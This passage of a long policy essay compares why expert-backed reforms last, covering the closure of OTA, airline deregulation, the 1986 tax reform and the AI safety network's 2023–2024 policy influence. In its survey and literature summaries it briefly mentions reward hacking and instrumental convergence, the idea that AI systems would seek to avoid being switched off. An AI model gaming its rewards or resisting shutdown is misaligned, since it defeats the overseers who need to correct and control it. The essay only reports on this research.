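The desire for a symbolic cut meant that some agency had to close, and OTA was chosen because it lacked a constituency. Old resentment may also have contributed. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, told the advocacy group CSRL (2026) that OTA "got into trouble in part" because of its prominent work on Star Wars. But that dispute was eleven years old by 1995, and Mack and his allies mostly talked about cost and duplication.

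### The successors and the attempts at revival

Congress first turned to the National Academies, private bodies of scientists that advise the government. Its requests for their reports rose from a typical 22 per two-year Congress to 59 in 1997–1998, then fell back within a few years. The academies' studies took 18 months on average, and negotiating the contract often took another six to nine. They were therefore no faster than OTA, and slowness had been one of the arguments for closing OTA.

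The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, began a trial of technology assessment in 2002 with a study of using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. It published 16 technology assessments between then and April 2020, fewer than one a year. In 2019 it created a larger science and technology team with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. The team also audits federal programmes and gives Congress technical help. According to the Congressional Research Service, no statute gave GAO the specific job of assessing technology. Its instructions came from reports attached to spending bills, and such reports are easier to change than a law.

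Attempts to reopen OTA itself have failed. Defense One's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reports that a House amendment to fund it lost by 217 to 195 in June 2018, largely on party lines. In 2019 the House, by then under Democratic control, approved $6 million for it, but the final law left the money out. Congress had commissioned a review from the National Academy of Public Administration, which recommended strengthening GAO and creating a small advisory office. The review did not consider reopening OTA, because Congress had declined to do so for almost 25 years. The revival had also become a mainly Democratic cause and lost the bipartisan support OTA once had.

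CSRL was still arguing for OTA in April 2026. The GAO team remains OTA's nearest replacement, but the team's future depends on GAO's, and GAO has also made enemies. In June 2025, after GAO found that the Trump administration was illegally withholding money, House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half. The final law that November kept its funding about level.

### Dissent and neutrality compared

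Both bodies were abolished soon after an election strengthened their opponents, and neither had organized public support. The public had helped Garwin defeat the SST, but people who disliked sonic booms had no particular reason to defend a White House committee about two years later. Industry doesn't seem to have played much part in either closure, although aviation companies had good reason to resent PSAC's members and some business leaders had distrusted OTA from the start.

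PSAC's members offended Nixon, the one person whose support they needed. They had a real effect before they lost their positions, and the next president, Ford, wanted a science office enough to help Congress restore one within three years. OTA offended far fewer people and was established by law, but it needed both chambers of Congress to approve its funding every year. Congress has not funded it since it closed more than thirty years ago. Keeping quiet might well have saved PSAC under Nixon, but OTA's closure suggests that it would have been only partial protection.

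## Airline deregulation and tax reform: why one lasted

Closing an agency can also help a policy backed by experts last. American economists argued for decades that the federal government should stop controlling air fares and routes. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended the controls and set a date for closing the agency that ran them. Economists also shaped the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which lowered tax rates and made up the lost revenue by cutting tax breaks. American airlines still choose their own fares and domestic routes, but Congress began restoring tax breaks within four years of the 1986 act.

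Political scientists explain the difference by policy feedback, meaning that a policy, once in force, changes the interests and groups that later defend or attack it. Congress may repeal a new programme, underfund it or expand it beyond its creators' plans. Haselswerdt (2014) argues in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* that these later decisions shape policy as much as the original vote does.

### The economists' case against airline regulation

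From 1938 an airline needed federal approval for any change in its fares, routes or ownership, according to the Transportation Research Board, part of the National Academies. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) soon took over this work. In forty years it admitted no new airlines to the group that flew the main long-distance routes, despite receiving 79 applications between 1950 and 1974.

Economists argued that the controls raised costs as well as fares. Suppose a flight with 100 seats costs $4,000 to operate. If it is 80% full, a fare of $50 covers the cost, but if it is half full, the fare must be $80. Because airlines could not compete on price, they tried to win passengers by offering more flights, which left more seats empty. The CAB then approved higher fares to cover the higher cost per passenger.

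In 1951 Lucile Keyes criticized the limits on new airlines, and Richard Caves published a fuller critique in 1962. The most persuasive evidence came from flights within a single state, which the CAB had no power to regulate. In 1965 Michael Levine, a law student, pointed out that airlines flying only within California charged far less than the regulated ones. In the mid-1970s the 338-mile flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $18.75, while the 339-mile flight from Chicago to Minneapolis cost $38.89. The large airlines attributed the gap to California's better weather and busier routes, but Senate investigators concluded that such differences explained only part of it.

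### How deregulation passed

The economists had made most of their case by 1970, but politicians took little notice. *Organizing Markets* (Avent-Holt 2012), a dissertation based on congressional hearings, finds that regulation went largely unquestioned until the economic crisis of the 1970s. Inflation then gave politicians a reason to care about fares. President Ford distrusted organized lobbies and had found that audiences liked his attacks on big government, so he asked a group of senior officials for specific proposals. In 1975 he replaced the CAB's chairman with John Robson, a lawyer who favoured deregulation, as Reason's *Freedom in the Skies 1979–1989* recounts.

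Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings early that year. Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, planned them around the economists' evidence and made CAB officials explain the California fares in public. Kennedy's subcommittee was responsible for administrative procedure, not aviation, so it had fewer ties to the airlines than the committee that normally oversaw them.

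President Carter appointed Alfred Kahn, a Cornell economist who had written a standard work on regulation, to lead the CAB in 1977. Kahn admitted that he could not tell one aircraft from another and called them "marginal costs with wings". He brought economists into senior posts, approved deep discounts and began letting airlines fly one another's routes before Congress changed the law.

Most large airlines opposed deregulation, as did the unions and many banks that had lent money for aircraft. But United, the largest airline, broke with the others because the CAB had long refused it new routes. Kahn, the regulator, was also already exposing the airlines to competition, so defeating the bill would no longer restore their protection, and some came to prefer a clear law to his decisions. The Senate passed its bill by 83 votes to 9 and the House by 363 to 8.

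No mass movement demanded airline deregulation. Its supporters included Ralph Nader's consumer groups, the retailer Sears and the National Association of Manufacturers, an unusual alliance but not a large membership campaign. In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk used the case to argue that a widely shared public interest can defeat an organized industry when experts agree, leaders in both parties see an advantage in reform, and a regulator can begin it on its own.

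In *What caused airline deregulation*, McDonnell asks whether economists or economic conditions deserve the credit. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1989 that regulation tends to collapse once it stops being profitable, and by the time of deregulation the airlines had spent much of their protected income on extra flights and high wages. This may explain why they did not fight deregulation harder. But most did fight it, so they evidently still valued regulation, and low profits alone could have led Congress to grant them higher fares or subsidies. The economists' agreement helps to explain why Congress chose competition instead.

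### The Tax Reform Act of 1986

Economists had also argued for many years that Congress should tax more kinds of income at lower rates. They objected that tax breaks led people to choose investments for the tax savings. Suppose an investor loses $30,000 on an office building but can report a loss of $100,000 for tax purposes. At a tax rate of 50%, the deduction saves $50,000, so the investor comes out $20,000 ahead. At 28%, it saves only $28,000, and the investor ends up $2,000 worse off. Lower rates make each remaining tax break less valuable, and closing tax breaks raises the money to lower the rates.

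Treasury economists turned this argument into a detailed plan in 1984, working largely out of lobbyists' reach. The final act cut the income tax rate on the highest earners from 50% to 28% and the corporate rate from 46% to 34%. It ended a large tax credit for business investment, the lower rate on capital gains (profits from selling assets) and the deductions for state sales taxes and most consumer interest. It also restricted the use of paper losses from property and other tax shelters.

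Most Americans were unexcited by the plan, according to polls, although Dan Rostenkowski, the Democrat who led the House tax committee, drew tens of thousands of letters by asking television viewers to write to him. Businesses were split, much as the airlines had been. Retailers and other companies that paid close to the full rate stood to gain, while property developers and heavy industry stood to lose. President Reagan wanted lower rates, many Democrats wanted to close loopholes, and neither party wanted to be blamed for killing the reform. The Senate passed its version 97 to 3.

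Congress began undoing the bargain in 1990, when it raised the top rate to 31% and kept the capital gains rate at 28%. In 1993 it raised the top rate to 39.6%. A $1,000 deduction, worth $280 to a top earner under the 1986 act, was now worth $396, so lobbyists had more to gain from each new break. In 1997 Congress cut the main capital gains rate to 20% and added credits for children and college fees. In 2004 it restored the deduction for sales taxes. A presidential panel counted nearly 15,000 changes to the tax code between 1986 and 2005, more than two a day. In 2025 Congress brought back a deduction for interest on some car loans, which the 1986 act had phased out.

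Parts of the reform lasted. The top rate has never gone back to 50%, the corporate rate stayed at 34% or 35% until Congress cut it in 2017, and the limits on real estate tax shelters remain. But Congress abandoned the promise to keep rates low by doing without special tax breaks.

### Pierson and Patashnik on what makes a reform last

The political scientist Paul Pierson set out the main theory of policy feedback in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). A policy can give people resources, such as a pension, that they will organize to protect. It can also change what they know and expect, so that they make plans that depend on it. Pierson later summarized the idea as "public policies can reconfigure politics", a line quoted in Peter May and Ashley Jochim's *Policy Regime Perspectives*.

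Pierson's comparison of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher shows why a policy's age matters. When Reagan proposed cutting early-retirement pensions in 1981, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to condemn the idea. Americans had paid into Social Security for more than forty years, and millions were living on it. Thatcher's government was able to cut future payments from Britain's earnings-related state pension in 1986 because the scheme had begun only in 1978 and few people yet drew much from it.

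Pensions pay identifiable people, but many expert reforms spread small benefits across the whole public and impose losses on organized groups. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik concluded that such reforms last when they break up the institutions and alliances that supported the old policy, and when companies and customers invest in the new one.

Airline deregulation abolished the industry's regulator and changed the airlines' interests. The Civil Aeronautics Board lost its power over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over fares a year later. It closed at the start of 1985, so airlines that wanted protection no longer had an agency to ask. New companies entered the market and several old ones went bankrupt. The survivors built networks around hub airports, developed computer systems that changed fares constantly, and set up frequent-flyer schemes. They no longer had a common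 interest in regulation, because any new regulator would have had to take routes or airport slots from some of them. The 1978 act had also guaranteed air service to small towns for ten years, with subsidies, and Congress later made the guarantee permanent, so these towns no longer had a strong reason to seek the old system's return.

The 1986 act left in place the House and Senate committees that wrote tax law. Their members could still win gratitude and campaign donations by granting exceptions, and lobbyists kept their clients. Taxpayers enjoyed the lower rates but did not need to build anything that depended on a simpler tax code, and any of them could accept a new deduction without giving up the lower rate.

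Patashnik's other cases include cuts to farm subsidies and the federal purchasing reforms of the 1990s. The purchasing reforms changed how officials bought things but left the old interest groups and congressional incentives in place. Kelman, who had led those reforms, welcomed Patashnik's argument in *How to sustain reforms* (2008).

| Reform | Who could still undo it | Investment in the new policy | Later history |
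|---|---|---|---|
| Airline deregulation, 1978 | Congress, which would have needed to create a new agency | New airlines, hubs and pricing systems | Airlines still set fares and domestic routes |
| Tax reform, 1986 | The same tax committees | Little | Lower rates partly survived, but many tax breaks returned |
| Sulphur dioxide trading, 1990 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the courts | Pollution permits and cleaner power stations | Emissions stayed low, but the market collapsed by 2012 |
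| Farm subsidy cuts, 1996 | The same agriculture committees | Little | Emergency payments began in 1998, and price-linked subsidies returned in 2002 |

Sulphur dioxide trading complicates the theory. Economists designed the permits, which power companies could buy and sell, and in 2008 Patashnik could reasonably treat the scheme as a success. New EPA rules and court decisions then restricted trading between states. Permits that had once sold for more than $1,000 were worth less than a dollar by 2012. The companies' investment in cleaner equipment helped keep emissions down, but their investment in permits did not save the market, because regulators and judges could change the permits' value without repealing the law.

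The comparison is also uneven because a government can manage without an agency that sets air fares, but it always needs tax revenue and therefore a committee to write tax laws. Economists could not have protected the 1986 act by abolishing those committees. Deregulation may also have lasted partly because it worked. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, associate it with benefits to consumers, though they describe a "long and bumpy" transition in which some groups lost. They find little reason to second-guess the decision to deregulate.

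The act has lasted, though not everyone approves of it and it did not end regulation. Button calls its name something of a misnomer, since many economic rules on air transport remain, such as the ban on foreign control of American airlines. Mystal (2025), in *Who Gave Away the Skies to the Airlines?*, blames the act for miserable air travel. Critics have made similar complaints for decades without persuading Congress to recreate the CAB. A policy can therefore outlast its popularity if it would be difficult to undo and nobody powerful would gain from undoing it.

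### Policies that provoke a backlash

Feedback can also destroy a policy. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, distinguish self-reinforcing feedback, which builds support, from self-undermining feedback, which strengthens the opposition. They criticize policy analysts for usually asking only whether a proposal can pass, and offer a checklist of warning signs for what may happen afterwards. Patashnik's later book, *Countermobilization* (2023), is about backlash.

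In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, to cover very large medical bills. It charged wealthier pensioners up to $800 a year, though many of them already had private cover. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's account of Patashnik's work, pensioners had to pay at once for benefits they would receive later. The people the law was meant to help became its most effective opponents, and Congress repealed it in 1989 after protests.

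The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law, shows both kinds of feedback. Scheffler (2024) points out that the law survived several attempts to destroy it, but Congress and the courts removed or weakened some of its most important provisions, a few of them before they had taken effect. He attributes these losses partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which a choice that helps a law pass also makes it easier to undo.

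Two of the lost provisions were favourites of health economists. One was a 40% tax on the most expensive employer health plans, meant to discourage wasteful spending. About a hundred economists and policy analysts signed a letter defending it in 2015, but employers and unions opposed it. Congress had already delayed the tax to ease the law's passage. It postponed the tax twice more and repealed it in 2019, after the House voted 419 to 6 for repeal. The other provision created a board of 15 experts with power to restrain Medicare's costs, but the board never had any members and Congress abolished it in 2018. Patients, hospitals and state governments defended the parts of the law that gave people insurance, while these two provisions had little support beyond the experts.

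Even a policy with a loyal constituency may not grow. Medicare has been a great political success, but Patashnik and Zelizer note that it did not lead to coverage for other groups, as some of its sponsors had hoped it would.

### How often agencies and programmes survive

Case studies can mislead if scholars pick the most striking reforms, so it helps to count how many survive across a larger group. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, David Lewis (2002) compiled a list of 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period, 251 of them (59%), including the Office of Technology Assessment, had closed or lost their identity in a reorganization.

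Lewis used a Cox model, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the risk that a surviving agency will end in a given year. Having a president from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created raised that risk by about 67%. If the normal risk were 4% a year, it would rise to about 6.7%, and the chance of surviving eight such years would fall from 72% to 57%. Lewis estimated that the risk more than tripled when one party had controlled both the White House and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party now controlled both.

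A change of party control in the House alone had no clear effect. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) summarize the American research as showing that an "unfriendly majority" endangers agencies, but in Lewis's figures the majority mattered mainly when the president was on its side. When government is divided, an agency's supporters can use the part they control to protect it.

Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in any year as those created by executive action. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, calculated that statutory agencies were therefore 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last 15 years and 20 to 30 points more likely to last 50. Agencies also tended to last longer if their leaders had fixed terms or had to include members from both parties. Lewis argues that these protections keep an agency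 closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close it. The protections may be weaker since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets presidents dismiss the heads of most such agencies.

In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Carpenter and Lewis offered an explanation that gives less weight to party. Politicians cannot know in advance whether a new agency will do its job, and they cannot easily reverse a decision to close it, so they learn from its failures before they act. Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to close when public money was tight, which suggests that closures often have motives other than saving money.

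Evidence from Britain favours the political explanation. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied what happened to the government's executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted media attention. An agency's record against its performance targets made no difference to its risk of closure.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal programmes, which can end while the agencies that run them survive. They followed 2,059 established between 1971 and 2003, and found that Congress cut, altered or ended them more often after control passed from one party to the other. Programme terminations rose sharply in Reagan's first year, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik said that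 their study put a programme's risk of ending or changing fundamentally at 4% to 5% a year during its first decade. At that rate, 60% to 66% would reach their tenth year intact.

None of these studies identifies which agencies or programmes experts designed, so they cannot show whether expert-made policy lasts longer than other policy. Lewis left out purely advisory bodies, through which experts often exert influence. Congress may also prefer to write a statute when an agency already has broad support, and that support would then explain some of the statute's apparent effect. And when the government closes an agency, it usually moves the agency's functions elsewhere, so the closure is weak evidence that the work ended.

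The CAB shows how little one can infer about a single case from an average. It had a statute, fixed terms and members from both parties. Democratic majorities in Congress passed, and Democratic presidents signed, both the 1938 law that set up airline regulation and the 1978 law that ordered the CAB's closure. It closed because politicians in both parties had stopped believing in its purpose. An expert who had supported airline regulation would count the closure as a defeat, but Kahn considered it the point of the reform.

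### Conditions for durability

The statistics support giving a policy a statutory basis and seeking friends in both parties. The case for the other conditions below rests on a small number of reforms, though they come from quite different fields. A policy is more likely to last when:

- ending it would take a new law, and its funding does not depend on a vote every year;
- the body that ran the old policy, or could restore it, has closed or lost its powers;
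- companies, officials or members of the public have made investments that they would lose if it ended, as chemical companies did when they developed substitutes that spare the ozone layer;
- an organized group receives benefits early, while those who bear the costs are few, divided or compensated;
- it has committed supporters in both main parties, so that one election cannot remove them all from power.

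## The AI safety network and its policy gains of 2023–2024

In 2023 and 2024, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union adopted several measures that people in the AI safety network had advocated. Only the European Union passed a law. The British and American measures rested on decisions that a new government could reverse on its own.

### A small field with one main funder

About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organizations in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and 500 worked on policy and advocacy. These figures are rough because they omit many university researchers and include some centres where only part of the staff study severe risks. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working to make AI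 safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Some members of the AI safety network work for nonprofits, such as METR, which tests models, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies regulation. Others work in government institutes or on safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Many trained together at MATS, a research programme that began with five fellows. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and admits 4–7% of applicants. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Competitive selection and shared training are among the signs of cohesion that Cross proposed.

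Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the field's largest funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and recruitment in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million in 2025. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped funding the field, it could lose most of its income, a more sudden loss than nuclear arms control groups suffered when the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding them.

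The network also has close ties to the companies it hopes to restrain. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, listed many of them. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he said he would give any profit to philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Safety researchers who depend on AI companies for jobs and access to models may also come to see problems as the companies do, as bank supervisors did in Basel.

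### Ahmed and colleagues' study

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, examined the network in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They studied four sites where its members recruit people and produce knowledge:

- web forums and career advice;
- forecasts of AI progress;
- safety research papers;
- prize competitions.

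*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study by Ahmed and her colleagues as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and competitions. The researchers concluded that the network's recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice through the same community and join an AI company, while still following safety research on the forum. Ahmed and her colleagues expected the network's members to keep their influence on public debate because they hold jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations. According to *Epistemic Norms*, they also found that the network relied heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members risked coming to think alike.

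The study calls the network an epistemic community, but its definition requires only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Haas also required common causal beliefs and a common policy aim. Because the study mainly describes how the community works, it cannot show that the community caused any particular government decision.

### How far the network fits Haas's definition

The network fits best on values. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes Ahmed and colleagues' description of practitioners as people who want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events". Many came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

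Members also share a basic account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers had not intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned such worries into research topics, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

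The network's standards of evidence are harder to assess. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. The researchers may agree on what counts as good evidence, but Haas also expected an epistemic community to have an authoritative claim to knowledge, and that depends partly on outsiders accepting its work.

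One test of those standards came in January 2024, when RAND published an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack. Teams with access to a language model did not produce measurably better plans than teams with only the internet. Publishing this result counts in RAND's favour, because it had received money from Open Philanthropy and its experts had warned Congress about this danger. The experts stood by their warning because later models might be more capable. That was reasonable, since several companies added safeguards in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that new models would help novices. But a prediction about future models is hard to refute with evidence from present ones, which makes Haas's test difficult to apply.

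Members broadly agreed that someone should test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities, but they agreed on little else about policy. Some wanted to halt the development of more powerful AI, while others worked on it for a living. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND sent congressional staff a plan to require developers of advanced AI to get a licence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June that licensing "looks like picking winners".

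Experts disagree about the size of the risk, and this is where the network falls furthest short of Haas's model. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, at 5%. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, published in 2025, found that they fell into two camps, which saw AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that people might fail to control. Most respondents (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as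 avoiding being switched off.

In Haas's scheme, AI research as a whole is a discipline, so the safety network can be an epistemic community even though AI researchers disagree with one another. But "expert network" is the safer term, because the disagreement means the network cannot speak for AI experts in general. The atmospheric scientists of 1987 at least agreed on how CFCs damage ozone, whereas AI researchers have no comparable agreement about whether future systems would escape control.

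Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, had judged a broader group more favourably, one that included AI researchers, technology workers and campaigners. He thought it largely met Cross's conditions for influence. The issue was new and politically salient, members had access to decision-makers, they could produce figures on matters such as bias, and they had got involved while the terms of debate were still open. They also seemed more united than their opponents. The group benefited, too, from a shortage of AI specialists at companies. In 2018 Google said it would not renew a Pentagon contract after 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. Belfield warned that the opportunity might shrink as the subject became more familiar and more partisan, although new breakthroughs could keep raising new problems. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was such a breakthrough.

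### How the ideas reached governments

| Date | Measure | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | British taskforce on advanced AI models | Ministerial decision |
| 30 October 2023 | American executive order on AI | Presidential order, using powers from a 1950 law |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit and declaration | None; the declaration was not binding |
| November 2023 | British and American AI safety institutes | Ministerial and departmental decisions |
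| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act takes effect, with duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 | European legislation |

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Politico reported that the center had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy late in 2022. The statement contained no policy proposal, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign. An open letter that March had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, judged that the letter did nothing to slow AI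 down. The May statement changed what politicians were willing to say. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September.

The British government published plans for light regulation in March 2023. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce to build national expertise in AI and work on safety. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of the three companies in May, and in June he chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to build "God-like AI". He recruited safety researchers and made testing for severe risks the taskforce's main work. The network's part in running the taskforce is well documented, but the claim that it persuaded Sunak to create the taskforce is an inference, because the government announced the money before it appointed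 Hogarth and before the extinction statement appeared.

Sunak then invited other governments to Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Diplomats negotiated the wording, so it can't be attributed to one group of experts. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the US Commerce Department set up an institute of the same name. The American institute later hired Paul Christiano, who had founded the research group that became METR, as its head of AI safety. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names.

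President Biden's executive order required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to report how they protected it and what their safety tests found. A company with 25,000 of the best chips of 2023, each performing 400 trillion operations a second in practice, would reach that threshold in about 116 days. No known model had used that much computing power. Outside estimates for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, were about a fifth of the threshold.

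The order is the best evidence that the network helped write policy. Alstott had worked in the Biden White House before he joined RAND, and Politico reported in December 2023 that he and others at RAND had helped draft the order, especially its reporting requirements. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had almost entirely funded. The source of the order's 10²⁶ threshold is less certain. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used that figure as an example of a possible threshold. The White House may have taken it from the paper, or each may have arrived separately at a round number just above the computation used to train the largest existing models. Much of the order dealt with other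 subjects, such as discrimination, privacy and jobs, on which other groups had pressed the White House.

The European case began before ChatGPT. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and had no rules for models with many uses. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, publicly urged the EU to cover those models. Member governments added them to their version in 2022, and the Parliament wrote stricter duties in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed to rely on codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European companies such as France's Mistral. The December compromise kept binding rules. Any developer of a general-purpose model must document it. If the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and the developer must also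 test it, secure it and report serious incidents. The institute's submissions show that it asked early for this coverage, but not how much it influenced a bargain among three EU institutions, each with its own reasons to agree.

### The dispute over fellows in Congress

The network's best-known route into Washington, a fellowship program, produced much less. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and research institutes. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, had started with nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy. The three senators whom Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had chosen to work with him on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had moved directly from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal,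 who was planning an AI licensing law.

Critics objected to the network's policy priorities and to its funding of fellows. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other present harms. She also thought licensing would protect the companies already in the lead. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had an interest.

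Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and did not send fellows to particular offices. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider applicants who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though the document also welcomed ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said licensing would burden the leading companies most and smaller ones would not need a licence. Senate offices said senators made their own decisions, and Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

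Both Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other organizations had long paid for science fellows in Congress, which has few technical staff. Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023) describes Horizon's purpose as bringing people who understand technology into public service. The need for such people had grown since Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, though a privately funded fellow on one senator's staff isn't a neutral replacement for that office.

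Open Philanthropy's website said the fellows would help draft legislation. The reporting established that they had access, but it did not identify any provision they had written. Congress never passed Blumenthal's licensing plan, and none of the main gains of 2023 came through Congress. The fellowship may matter more in the long run. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which was written to encourage donations, says that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service.

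### ChatGPT, company support and national ambition

The release of ChatGPT explains the timing of these measures better than the network does. People had warned about dangerous AI since the early 2000s with little effect on governments, but governments acted within a year of the release. The public mostly just used ChatGPT and read about it. Only small groups protested outside the Bletchley summit, so politicians were responding to widespread public attention rather than to a mass movement.

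Governments would probably have acted on AI without the network. As with the ABM Treaty, the experts' influence is easier to see in the terms of the rules than in their timing. China issued rules for generative AI in July 2023, although the network had little presence in its government, and those rules were largely about what chatbots could say. The American and European rules singled out models by the computing power used to train them and required developers to report or carry out safety tests, as researchers in the network had proposed.

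Company support made the measures easier to adopt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July. Governments had few experts of their own and needed the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. But the measures the companies accepted required little of them. No known model reached the American threshold, and the Bletchley promises were voluntary. When the EU proposed binding duties, Mistral and the governments of three large countries resisted. The network had therefore not yet shown that it could defeat a united industry, which it would need to do when companies organized against state laws.

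National ambition helps explain the speed. Sunak said in June 2023 that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on the first day of his summit, and European politicians wanted the first comprehensive AI law. The network already had a plan to offer governments that were in a hurry to lead. Most of these measures would probably not have existed by 2024 without ChatGPT. Governments might have acted just as quickly without the network but paid much less attention to catastrophic risks.

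### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI, the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs it, and Britain's AISI helps run its secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. Its list of countries includes China but not the United States.

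The report makes no policy recommendations, and its advisory panel endorses no regulatory approach. The Office of Technology Assessment followed the same rule, which lets people who disagree about regulation work together. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, both well-known sceptics about imminent catastrophe, contributed alongside people from safety organizations such as Apollo Research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that reviewed drafts, but the writers had full control of the text.

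The second edition also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The experts Haas described ruled options out themselves, but the report only summarizes the evidence and leaves that decision to governments.

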